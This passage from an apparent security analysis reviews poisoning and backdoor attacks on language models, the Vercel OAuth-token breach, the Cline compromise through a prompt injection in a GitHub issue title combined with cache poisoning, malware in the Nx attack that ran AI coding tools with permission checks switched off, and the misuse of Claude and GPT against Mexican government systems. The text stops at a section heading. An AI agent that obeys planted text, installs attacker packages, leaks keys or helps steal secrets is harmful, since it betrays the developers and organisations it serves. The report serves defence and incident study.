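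By one estimate, poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The poisoned text would need to make up 0.001% of the training data, which is 20 million tokens, or about 500 per article. This is nearly 50 times as much text as in the 250-document experiment, but it is still cheap because a language model can write the articles.

If the share of poisoned data is what matters for false claims, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows, as was once assumed for backdoors. There is some reason to expect this. An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. But many accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a common drug, and The Pile contained over 14 million references to the study's topics. Obscure subjects would then be the easiest to poison, since they have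 few accurate pages.

### Data that the buyer controls

Pretraining is out of a buyer's hands, but many buyers train or supply a system with data of their own.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its past support conversations lets its customers write some of the training data. Adding more clean data does not make poisoning harder here either. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In each case, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time.

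A harder backdoor required more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use a tool. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did from about 1,000 upwards. Here too, the proportion of training data that was poisoned made no consistent difference.

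Further clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests worked over 90% of the time until clean training on human preferences deactivated it. But in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor in agents for software tasks still worked 44% or 55% of the time, depending on the model, after clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). When the researchers designed the backdoor to last, the figures rose to 81% and 74%. A buyer who finds poison in its fine-tuning data would do better to start again from the original model.

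An attacker can tamper with a model's weights directly, without poisoning any data, before an organisation downloads them. In 2024, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*). Batzolis and colleagues write that a model can seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. A buyer should therefore test the exact version it intends to run. Combining a clean model with a compromised one can also carry the compromised model's backdoor into the result.

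An attacker who can write to the document store from which a company's model retrieves information needs far fewer documents than one who targets training. A poisoned training document has to influence the model despite billions of others, but a retrieved document only has to rank near the top for one question. In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, each document contained text that matched the target question, so that the search would find it, and text that led the model to the attacker's answer. Later researchers extended this to agents. Hu and colleagues cite AgentPoison, also from 2024, which poisons an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base.

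Many assistants keep notes about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to add favourable notes about themselves (Microsoft, 2026). They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days of checking AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Free software lets any website add such a button. Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored the notes, but says some attempts that once worked on Copilot no longer do. The count misses buttons that people clicked on websites without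 receiving the link by email.

These prompts are the best evidence here of poisoning outside experiments, and they were attempts at marketing. The training studies all concern models that researchers poisoned, and none names a commercial model that an outsider is known to have poisoned through its training data. That is limited reassurance, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

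### When a poisoned document is also an instruction

Unlike a prompt injection, a poisoned document can cause harm without containing any instructions. Suppose someone plants a false refund policy in a company's document store. An assistant that quotes it to customers is using documents as the company intended, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect the policy. Removing the assistant's access to email and files wouldn't help either, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

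The two techniques combine in the assistant's memory. The assistant obeys Microsoft's marketing prompts once as instructions, but they leave behind a stored "fact" that biases its recommendations for months, when the user may no longer remember the click. The CoSnitch attack on Copilot Personal similarly left a false memory.

The rare trigger that Hu and colleagues tested also combines data poisoning with prompt injection. The attacker first poisons the training data and later places the trigger on a page the agent will read. The second step looks like prompt injection, but the planted text is only a row of punctuation marks. It contains no instruction that a person or filter could recognise, because the model learned the instruction during training.

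### Which defences are open to whom

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. For pretraining data, only the model provider can keep one and act on it. Graf and colleagues suggest that providers handle a page's comments separately from its main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare copies of a page over time to spot new material from users. They also tested having a model rewrite web pages before training. This removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims remained.

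A filter has to be very good to stop an attack that needs so few documents. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the raw collection and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can also falsify provenance records to disguise poisoned data.

The buyer is in the provider's position with its own data, but has much less of it to watch. It can limit who may add to the document store or fine-tuning set, and record the author and date of every entry. If an account turns out to be compromised, the company can then remove everything that account added. Microsoft advises users to review the entries saved in an assistant's memory and delete any they don't recognise. Security teams can search email and chat for links that open an AI assistant with a request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A cryptographic signature on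 downloaded weights proves that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher trained on clean data. Batzolis and colleagues write that many models come with no such check.

Testing for triggers is much harder for a buyer. Ordinary benchmarks don't help. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for the clean one, and the compromised medical models also matched their clean counterparts. Guessing an arbitrary string is impractical, because ten characters drawn from a set of 100 allow 10²⁰ combinations. A buyer can at least run an agent in a closed environment on tasks that contain the company's own name, products and file paths, since an attacker with a particular target might choose those as triggers.

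Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage belongs almost entirely to the provider, because a buyer rarely sees the training data and can't inspect the weights of a model it rents online.

A buyer can limit the damage, as with prompt injection. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and the buyer can block any command that is not on an approved list. Batzolis and colleagues warn that controls at this stage can seldom repair a compromised model on their own. Both can be right, because blocking a command prevents the harm but leaves the backdoor in place.

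Blocking commands doesn't stop a model from giving false answers. To catch those, the medical team built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. A hospital could run such a checker on any model without seeing its training data, but only for subjects the database covers.

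## The Vercel breach: an AI tool one employee had connected to company accounts

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems and read secrets belonging to some of its customers. The intruder got in through an AI tool that had lasting permission to use a Vercel employee's Google account. A thief had stolen that permission from the company that made the tool. The attack did not involve tricking or poisoning a model.

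That company, Context.ai, had released the tool in June 2025 as the Context AI Office Suite. Anyone could sign up and have AI agents build documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications, which required access to the user's accounts.

### From a game cheat to customers' secrets

The attack probably began on a Context.ai employee's computer. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox in February 2026 when Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved logins, infected the machine. The stolen logins included some for several developer services and for Google Workspace, Google's email and office software for organisations.

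Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection led to the breach, because it was the only one on record for Context.ai and came a month before the break-in there. Hudson Rock sells monitoring for stolen logins, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as part of its evidence, but that statement does not mention malware.

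The companies confirm the later steps. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in March the company found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment, the servers it rents from Amazon. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and closed the consumer product. It learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens.

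One of those tokens gave access to the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over that account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into an internal environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings an application reads when it runs. Developers often store database passwords and keys to other services in these variables. Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker used single sign-on or passwords found in the employee's email or files.

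On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected its start date for the attack to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. Early accounts, including Trend Micro's, had put the start in June 2024, which would have given the intruder 22 months.

Vercel has not said how many customers lost secrets. It first notified a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of others. Its review also found a second group of customer accounts with signs of compromise. SC Media's *Further Vercel customer data compromise confirmed* presented this as an earlier theft of customer data, but Vercel later said those compromises appear to be separate and do not seem to have started on its systems. It closed the incident on 16 October.

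Some of the secrets may have been circulating before Vercel warned anyone. One customer said OpenAI alerted him on 10 April to a leaked key he had stored only at Vercel. As Trend Micro points out, this is a single public report, and it does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach nine days before disclosing it.

Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, but CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes a Google analyst who thinks the seller is probably an impostor. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspects that AI sped up the attack, citing the attackers' speed and their knowledge of Vercel. Skilled people with good scripts might have shown both without AI.

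### Why the thief needed no password

When someone connects an application to a Google account, the application sends them to Google, where they log in and see a list of the permissions it requests. If they agree, Google issues the application an access token and a refresh token. The application sends the access token with each request, and when that token expires, it uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You* that the application stores both tokens on its own servers so that it can act on the user's behalf later.

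OAuth has advantages over handing out a password, because the application never learns the password and the user can cancel one application's access without affecting the others. But the login and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone, happen only once, before Google issues the tokens. A thief who copies the tokens afterwards doesn't have to pass either. Changing the password may not help, because such tokens survive the change, according to Trend Micro.

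The theft is also hard to notice. Yagub Rahimov of Polygraf AI notes in SecurityBrief UK that the attacker used a valid token as its permissions allowed. There were no failed logins to raise an alarm, and the requests could be mistaken for those of an application the employee had approved.

Context.ai responded to the intrusion in March by shutting down the server, but it did not revoke every user's tokens, a step that is easy to miss. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it, because Google decides whether a token is valid. Revoking them all when it found the intruder might have cut the attack short, depending on how far the attacker had got by then.

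### Who could have prevented it

*Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, counts the breach as an AI incident because an AI system was the way in. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* instead describes a decades-old pattern, in which an outside application stores many users' long-lived tokens with broad permissions in one place. Arcade sells security for agents, but its description fits the facts better, because a calendar application with the same permissions would have been just as useful to the thief. A more resistant model inside the Office Suite would have made no difference, and the model provider could not have prevented the breach.

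CyberScoop noted that Context.ai and Vercel each put some of the blame on the other. Both had a share.

**Context.ai** did not know for weeks that it had lost the tokens. It informed the affected users after the disclosure. By then it had closed the consumer product and added encryption, monitoring and stronger separation to its remaining AWS environment. Its business customers run a different product on their own systems, so a break-in at Context.ai should not expose their tokens in the same way.

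The employee signed up with a work account and granted what Context.ai calls "Allow All" permissions. This was careless, but a person who wants to try a tool has to judge, from a consent screen, a risk that falls mostly on other people. Vercel's customers had no dealings with Context.ai, and most had probably never heard of it.

**Vercel** let the employee make that decision alone. Google Workspace administrators can see and restrict which outside applications can access the organisation's accounts, but according to Context.ai, Vercel's settings let the employee grant broad access. Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai, so Context.ai did not count as a vendor, and a company's usual supplier checks start with a purchase. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap".

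Vercel was also responsible for how much the attacker could read. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could view its value. The system decrypted all other variables for anyone with access. Trend Micro describes these variables as unencrypted, but Rauch, in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, says that Vercel encrypted all of them in storage. Storage encryption protects against someone who steals the disks, but not against an attacker who is using the system from inside, as this one was.

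The "sensitive" setting was off by default, so a developer had to turn it on for each secret. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could keep 500 to 1,500 credentials at Vercel. That estimate is too high because it counts every variable as a credential, but even if only a fraction were, developers would have to remember to turn the setting on many times.

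Vercel has since reversed the default. It announced the change on 20 April (The Hacker News, *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack*, 2026), and a later release of its command-line tool applies it to variables for live and preview versions of an application unless the developer opts out. In July, Vercel began removing longer sensitive values from the logs it keeps when it builds an application (Healey, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*, 2026). Developers now choose between two types of variable, "Config" and "Secret", and nobody can view a Secret after saving it (Vercel, *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*).

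These changes would reduce the damage from a similar intrusion, but none of them concerns the Google settings that let the employee connect the tool.

Vercel also told customers to replace every exposed secret. It warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen database password would still work.

### Salesloft Drift: the same theft on a larger scale

Eight months earlier, an attacker had used the same method against far more organisations. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to their customer records in Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other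 systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The attacker could access only accounts connected to Drift.

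Drift's users were Salesloft's customers, so Drift was not a tool that a single employee had quietly signed up for. Approving a tool gives a company the chance to question the supplier and narrow its permissions, but the supplier can still lose the access tokens. Vercel was unlucky that one grant was enough for a breach, and a company that has approved fifty such tools can be breached through any of fifty suppliers.

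### How many tools nobody approved

The industry calls AI tools that employees use without approval "shadow AI". The many published figures on it need careful reading. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release for the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, says that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. But the study itself, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The share using unapproved AI must therefore be smaller, unless employers approved none of that use.

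The study also found that 67% of users reach AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts. An employee who uses a private account can leak whatever they paste into the tool, and the company may never see it. But the tool gets no access to the company's mailboxes or files unless someone also connects a work account, as the Vercel employee did.

Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, published *AI Security 2026* (2026) in July. Its press release, *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), calls companies' adoption of AI the "fastest-growing source of new exposure". Sophos gives no count of its own for this and relies on other vendors:

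- BeyondTrust reported 466.7% more active AI agents inside companies than a year earlier, which is nearly six times as many.
- In a survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, 75% of respondents had discovered unapproved AI tools. The same survey found that 71% of large enterprises had given AI agents access to core business systems, while 16% governed that access effectively.
- Early in 2026, more than 30,000 installations of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, were reachable from the internet.

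BeyondTrust and Saviynt sell products for controlling access, and Sophos uses similar figures on a sales page, including one that 82% of organisations had found AI tools or workflows they did not know existed. A company of ten thousand people would count towards that 82% if it found one employee using one such tool, so the figure can be accurate without showing how widespread these tools are. The number of agents is probably growing, but the size of the reported growth is less convincing because a count that starts low can multiply quickly. None of these figures shows how many of the tools hold a broad token for company accounts, which a company would need to know to judge its exposure to a breach like Vercel's.

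An organisation can see which outside applications employees have authorised for its own Google accounts, because the administrator's console lists them. Sophos recommends starting with an inventory of these tools and the permissions each one holds. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, summarises Sophos's further advice as treating an agent like a human user, with access only to what it needs.

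### Is the risk new or inherited?

In October 2026, the magazine TechRadar published two opinion pieces two days apart. Cooke (2026) argues in *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* that AI's autonomy introduces new risks, while Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they are given.

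Ed Williams, who runs security testing at LevelBlue, had made a fuller case for the second view in August, in TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*. He argues that organisations' weaknesses are largely those of five or ten years ago, such as unpatched systems, excessive privileges and insecure connections to third parties, and that AI lets attackers find and use them faster. In his view, treating AI as an exceptional threat pushes companies towards special AI products while the old gaps stay open. He also sees prompt injection as an extension of familiar problems such as checking a program's input.

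The Vercel breach is a near-perfect example of Williams's argument. Every control that might have stopped it existed before language models did, and an AI security product that inspects prompts would have had no prompts to check. Sophos likewise finds new exposure but no fundamentally new type of intrusion.

Still, AI tools can give an attacker more access to inherit. A calendar application needs only the calendar, but an agent meant to handle whatever its user asks is more useful with every account it can reach, so its maker has a reason to request access to everything and its user has a reason to agree. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, says that the attack required no new AI technique but that agents make such attacks worse, because young companies without mature security end up holding broad permissions for many customers. In *The model may not be your biggest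 risk*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one with tightly restricted access.

Williams's argument is weakest on prompt injection, which David C warned may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The EchoLeak attacker could turn Copilot's legitimate access against its user with just an email and no stolen token, and restricting that access would also have limited the work Copilot was meant to do. At Vercel, by contrast, an administrator could have blocked the Office Suite's access to company accounts, and the company would have lost only a tool it hadn't chosen.

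## The Cline compromise: a bug report that reached a coding assistant's releases

Cline is an open-source AI assistant, with more than 5 million installs, that edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine. On 17 February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of its command-line edition. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, the agent that people run on their own machines. The attacker used a stolen token, as at Vercel, but this theft probably began with a prompt injection in the title of a bug report that one of Cline's own AI tools read.

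### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an issue. GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to sort the report and write a first reply.

Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the weakness, describes in *Clinejection* how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic's component for running Claude inside a workflow responds by default only to people with permission to change the project's code. Cline opened it to everyone and gave Claude a shell, which let it run any command on the workflow's temporary machine. The workflow also copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. An attacker could disguise a title as an error message and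 use it to tell Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's installation script would then run the attacker's code before Claude could inspect it.

This access was of little use by itself, because the workflow could not change Cline's code and its only valuable secret was the API key for Claude. But the workflow could write to the project's build cache.

A build cache stores files, such as software libraries, that workflows would otherwise download again. Workflows on a GitHub project's main branch shared one cache, and at that time any of them could write to it, even those that had no use for it. Another Cline workflow published a test version every night. It took libraries from the cache and held the publishing credentials. If an attacker replaced those libraries, the nightly workflow would run the attacker's code and expose the credentials.

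GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can therefore add junk until GitHub deletes the real libraries, then save malicious ones under the same names. GitHub used to delete the excess once a day. In November 2025 it began doing so immediately, which shortened the attack to minutes. Khan had already published a tool that automates it.

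The credentials for publishing test versions of Cline could also publish ordinary releases. The two stores that carry Cline's code editor extension issue tokens per publisher, not per product. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

The attack needed both techniques. The prompt injection let an outsider run code in a workflow with few privileges, and the poisoned cache carried that code into a workflow with many. The next workflow runs the cached code, so one altered library is enough, whereas poisoned training data has to influence a model. Deleting the poisoned entry repairs the cache but does not recover a stolen credential.

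Khan (2024) had warned developers in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* never to run untrusted code on a project's main branch if other workflows there use the cache. He had poisoned the cache of Angular, a widely used web framework, and proved that he could reach the keys for publishing its website. He recalls in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that before then, developers commonly ran outsiders' code in a workflow and relied on restricting its GitHub token, a restriction Cline had also applied.

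### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of Cline's project and his own Anthropic key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time, though it was the most resistant model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the two results are hard to compare. But installing a package is routine in software work, and little about this request was suspicious.

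He worked out the later steps from Cline's public configuration and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its credentials.

Someone else apparently attacked Cline's real project. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched archives of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. An account called "glthub-actions", spelled with an L to resemble an official name, had opened the issue on Cline's project. The title contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper package. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as typical of his own tool. This is good evidence that someone poisoned the cache, but it does not identify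 the person.

The connection to the February release is less certain. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that a third party published the release with the exposed npm token. Bargury is highly confident that the same account was behind both the issue and the release. The order of events fits, but the account's owner could have passed the token to someone else. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the release contained no malware and the account had also attacked a test project that invited such attempts.

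The issue came twelve days before Khan's public disclosure on 9 February, so the disclosure did not give the attacker the idea. Khan had reported the flaw to Cline privately, but his test copy was public and had displayed his trial injections since 2 January. According to Bargury, the attacker probably found that copy.

### Eight hours on npm

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged it fourteen minutes later. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 19:30. By then npm had recorded about 4,000 downloads.

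That is close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The number of affected machines may be lower, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

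The attacker left Cline's program unchanged and added only an instruction to install OpenClaw. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because its background service can run commands, read credentials and survive a restart. Plate considers the impact low because the installation did not start that service. Plate's assessment is more convincing for this release. But Cline goes too far in saying that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk", because the release put an agent built for broad access on users' machines without their knowledge.

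Cline can already edit files and run commands, so even without OpenClaw, a malicious version could have stolen secrets from everyone who ran it.

### The Nx attack, which used agents already installed

Six months earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that is installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account, traces the attack to a workflow that checked the titles of proposed code changes. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command, so any commands in the title would run. The attackers used such a title to obtain a powerful GitHub token, then used that token to make the publishing workflow expose the npm token.

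The break-in at Nx did not involve a language model. Nx could remove the flaw completely by handling the title as plain data, as with SQL injection. Cline had no equivalent fix, because Claude had to read the title to sort the report.

Khan also publicly flagged the Nx flaw on 21 August 2025, about six hours after its introduction, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025). Nx removed it from the main branch the next day, but Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that an outdated branch kept it exploitable. The malicious versions appeared on 26 August and stayed up for four hours by the Nx team's count, or just over five by Kurmi's in *s1ngularity* (2025).

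They searched each victim's machine for secrets and posted what they found publicly, under the victim's own GitHub account. If the malware found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it started the tool with permission checks switched off and asked it for a list of files likely to hold secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools.

The AI-assisted search worked poorly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analysed a large sample of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. About half of the sample had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it may read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The AI tools succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files they helped to steal held fewer than 100 valid secrets. Investigators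 counted over 2,000 valid secrets in the whole leak, so ordinary code stole most of them.

The attackers rewrote their request to the AI tools twice during the attack. Wiz reported that a version claiming to be authorised security testing led to more refusals. These results are from August 2025, and a buyer shouldn't count on current tools failing to carry out such requests as often.

The victims of the Nx attack already had AI agents installed, whereas the Cline attacker delivered one to them. An organisation that gives developers such tools therefore has to monitor both who installs them and what they do. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends an alert whenever an AI tool opens password stores or credential files.

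Stolen credentials also kept working after the clean-up, as they later did at Context.ai. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub took down the pages displaying them. Attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private projects public.

### Which change would have broken the chain

Microsoft (2026) recommends testing AI agents in workflows against the "Agents Rule of Two". The rule forbids the combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", except that it counts the power to change things as equivalent to a way to send data out. Cline's sorting workflow failed this test even without considering the cache, because it combined public issues, the Anthropic key and a shell with web access. A reviewer might have excused that, since a leaked Anthropic key mainly costs money. But a reviewer could have seen the greater danger only by examining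 the sorting and publishing workflows together. The sorting workflow took text from the public and shared a cache with the publishing workflow, which held the publishing credentials.

Several single changes would have stopped the attack as Khan and Cline describe it.

| Change | Who could make it | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let only trusted contributors start the agent | Cline | Claude never reads the attacker's title | Claude no longer sorts reports from the public |
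| Remove the agent's shell and file editing | Cline | Claude reads the title but cannot install anything | Very little, as sorting needs only reading and labelling |
| Keep the cache out of publishing workflows | Cline | The malicious libraries never reach the credentials | A few minutes per release |
| Make the cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can start | GitHub | The attacker cannot plant the libraries | A few projects must rearrange their caching |
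| Delete the correct npm token on 9 February | Cline | The stolen token no longer works | None |

Removing the agent's access to the shell and file editing would have been the best single change, because it would have stopped the attack earliest while still letting the agent do its job. Separating the cache would have protected the releases, but a stranger could still have run commands on Cline's temporary machines and taken the Anthropic key.

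Even an agent without a shell may leak that key. Microsoft tested Anthropic's component and found that Claude's file-reading tool could open a system file containing the key, although Anthropic had isolated the shell from it. The researchers disguised the request as a compliance review and had Claude drop the key's recognisable first characters. Claude complied, and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not detect the key. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report.

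### Cline, its suppliers and its users

Cline had the largest share of responsibility because it chose the agent's permissions and missed repeated warnings. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and tried once more on 7 February. The only reply was a message with a ticket number. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes after he published on 9 February. If it had done so at any point in the first four weeks of January, the attacker's issue would have had no effect.

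While replacing its credentials after the disclosure, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. An npm management page then showed no active tokens, and Cline took that as confirmation that the right one was gone. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered the next day that it had replaced all its credentials and that users did not need to do anything. The npm token still worked six days later. Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working, and it no longer uses long-lived npm tokens.

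Cline could have closed that route earlier. Plate points out that it had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from an approved workflow without a stored token, but had apparently left the old token-based method enabled. Nx had moved to trusted publishing after it was attacked in 2025.

Anthropic, which made the agent component, had chosen a safe default and warned against changing it. By 20 November 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) labelled the setting that admits everyone "RISKY" and reserved it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Yet *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) found that Anthropic's own example workflow used the setting, with a comment saying it was required for issues from the public. Cline has not said whether it started from that example. Its workflow did have limited GitHub permissions, so a developer could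 have read the warning and believed the design complied. The warning should also have covered the shell and the cache.

RyotaK reported the problem to Anthropic on 17 January, and Anthropic spent the following months closing ways for secrets to leak. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the component to everyone.

Other organisations had made the same mistake. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes the pattern with agents from several AI companies and counts at least five Fortune 500 companies among those affected. Google's Gemini project was also vulnerable, and Google patched it within four days. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the finding on 4 December, 17 days before Cline added its workflow. By June 2026 Microsoft had seen injection attempts against AI workflows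 in public projects, including one in a comment that browsers hide but a model reads.

GitHub could protect all these projects at once, and it did close the path through the cache. Since 26 June 2026, workflows that outsiders can start have had read-only access to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). The fix came more than two years after Khan's first warning and seven months after a GitHub change to cache deletion made the attack faster.

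The organisations that installed Cline could not have prevented the theft, but they could have avoided installing the release. Likhith recommends waiting about two days before accepting any new package version, a check that StepSecurity sells. The delay would have worked here because an automated scanner caught the release within minutes, without relying on early users falling victim. It would also hold back urgent security fixes, unless someone approved them by hand.

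Version 2.3.0 also lacked the signed record of origin that trusted publishing attaches to a release. An organisation could refuse a new version of a package if it lacks this record and earlier versions had it. Plate thinks people can check the record only for the packages they choose themselves, because those bring in hundreds or thousands of others. Plate wants npm to provide tools for checking the rest.

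Another option is to stop packages from running scripts during installation, which GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* calls the most effective defence. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported in June that npm would block such scripts by default from version 12, due in July. That setting would have stopped the 4,000 downloads from installing OpenClaw, but it would not have helped if the attacker had altered Cline's own code, because the malicious code would have run when a developer started Cline.

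## The Mexican government intrusions: attackers using commercial AI models

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of Mexican government bodies with the help of commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The attacker misused working models, so they needed only accounts with the two companies and targets with ordinary weaknesses.

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the intrusions while searching the internet for traces of active attacks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the evidence was publicly accessible and included long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit published a first account in late February and a technical report in April. It also asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, to examine the attack on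 Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

Investigators usually have only the traces an attacker leaves on the victim's machines. Here they could read the attacker's requests and the model's replies. These exchanges are much better evidence of what AI contributed, but weaker evidence of the damage, because the requests or replies can contain exaggerated claims of success. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first account.

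Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Gambit does not think a foreign government was involved. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

### Claude broke in and GPT read the results

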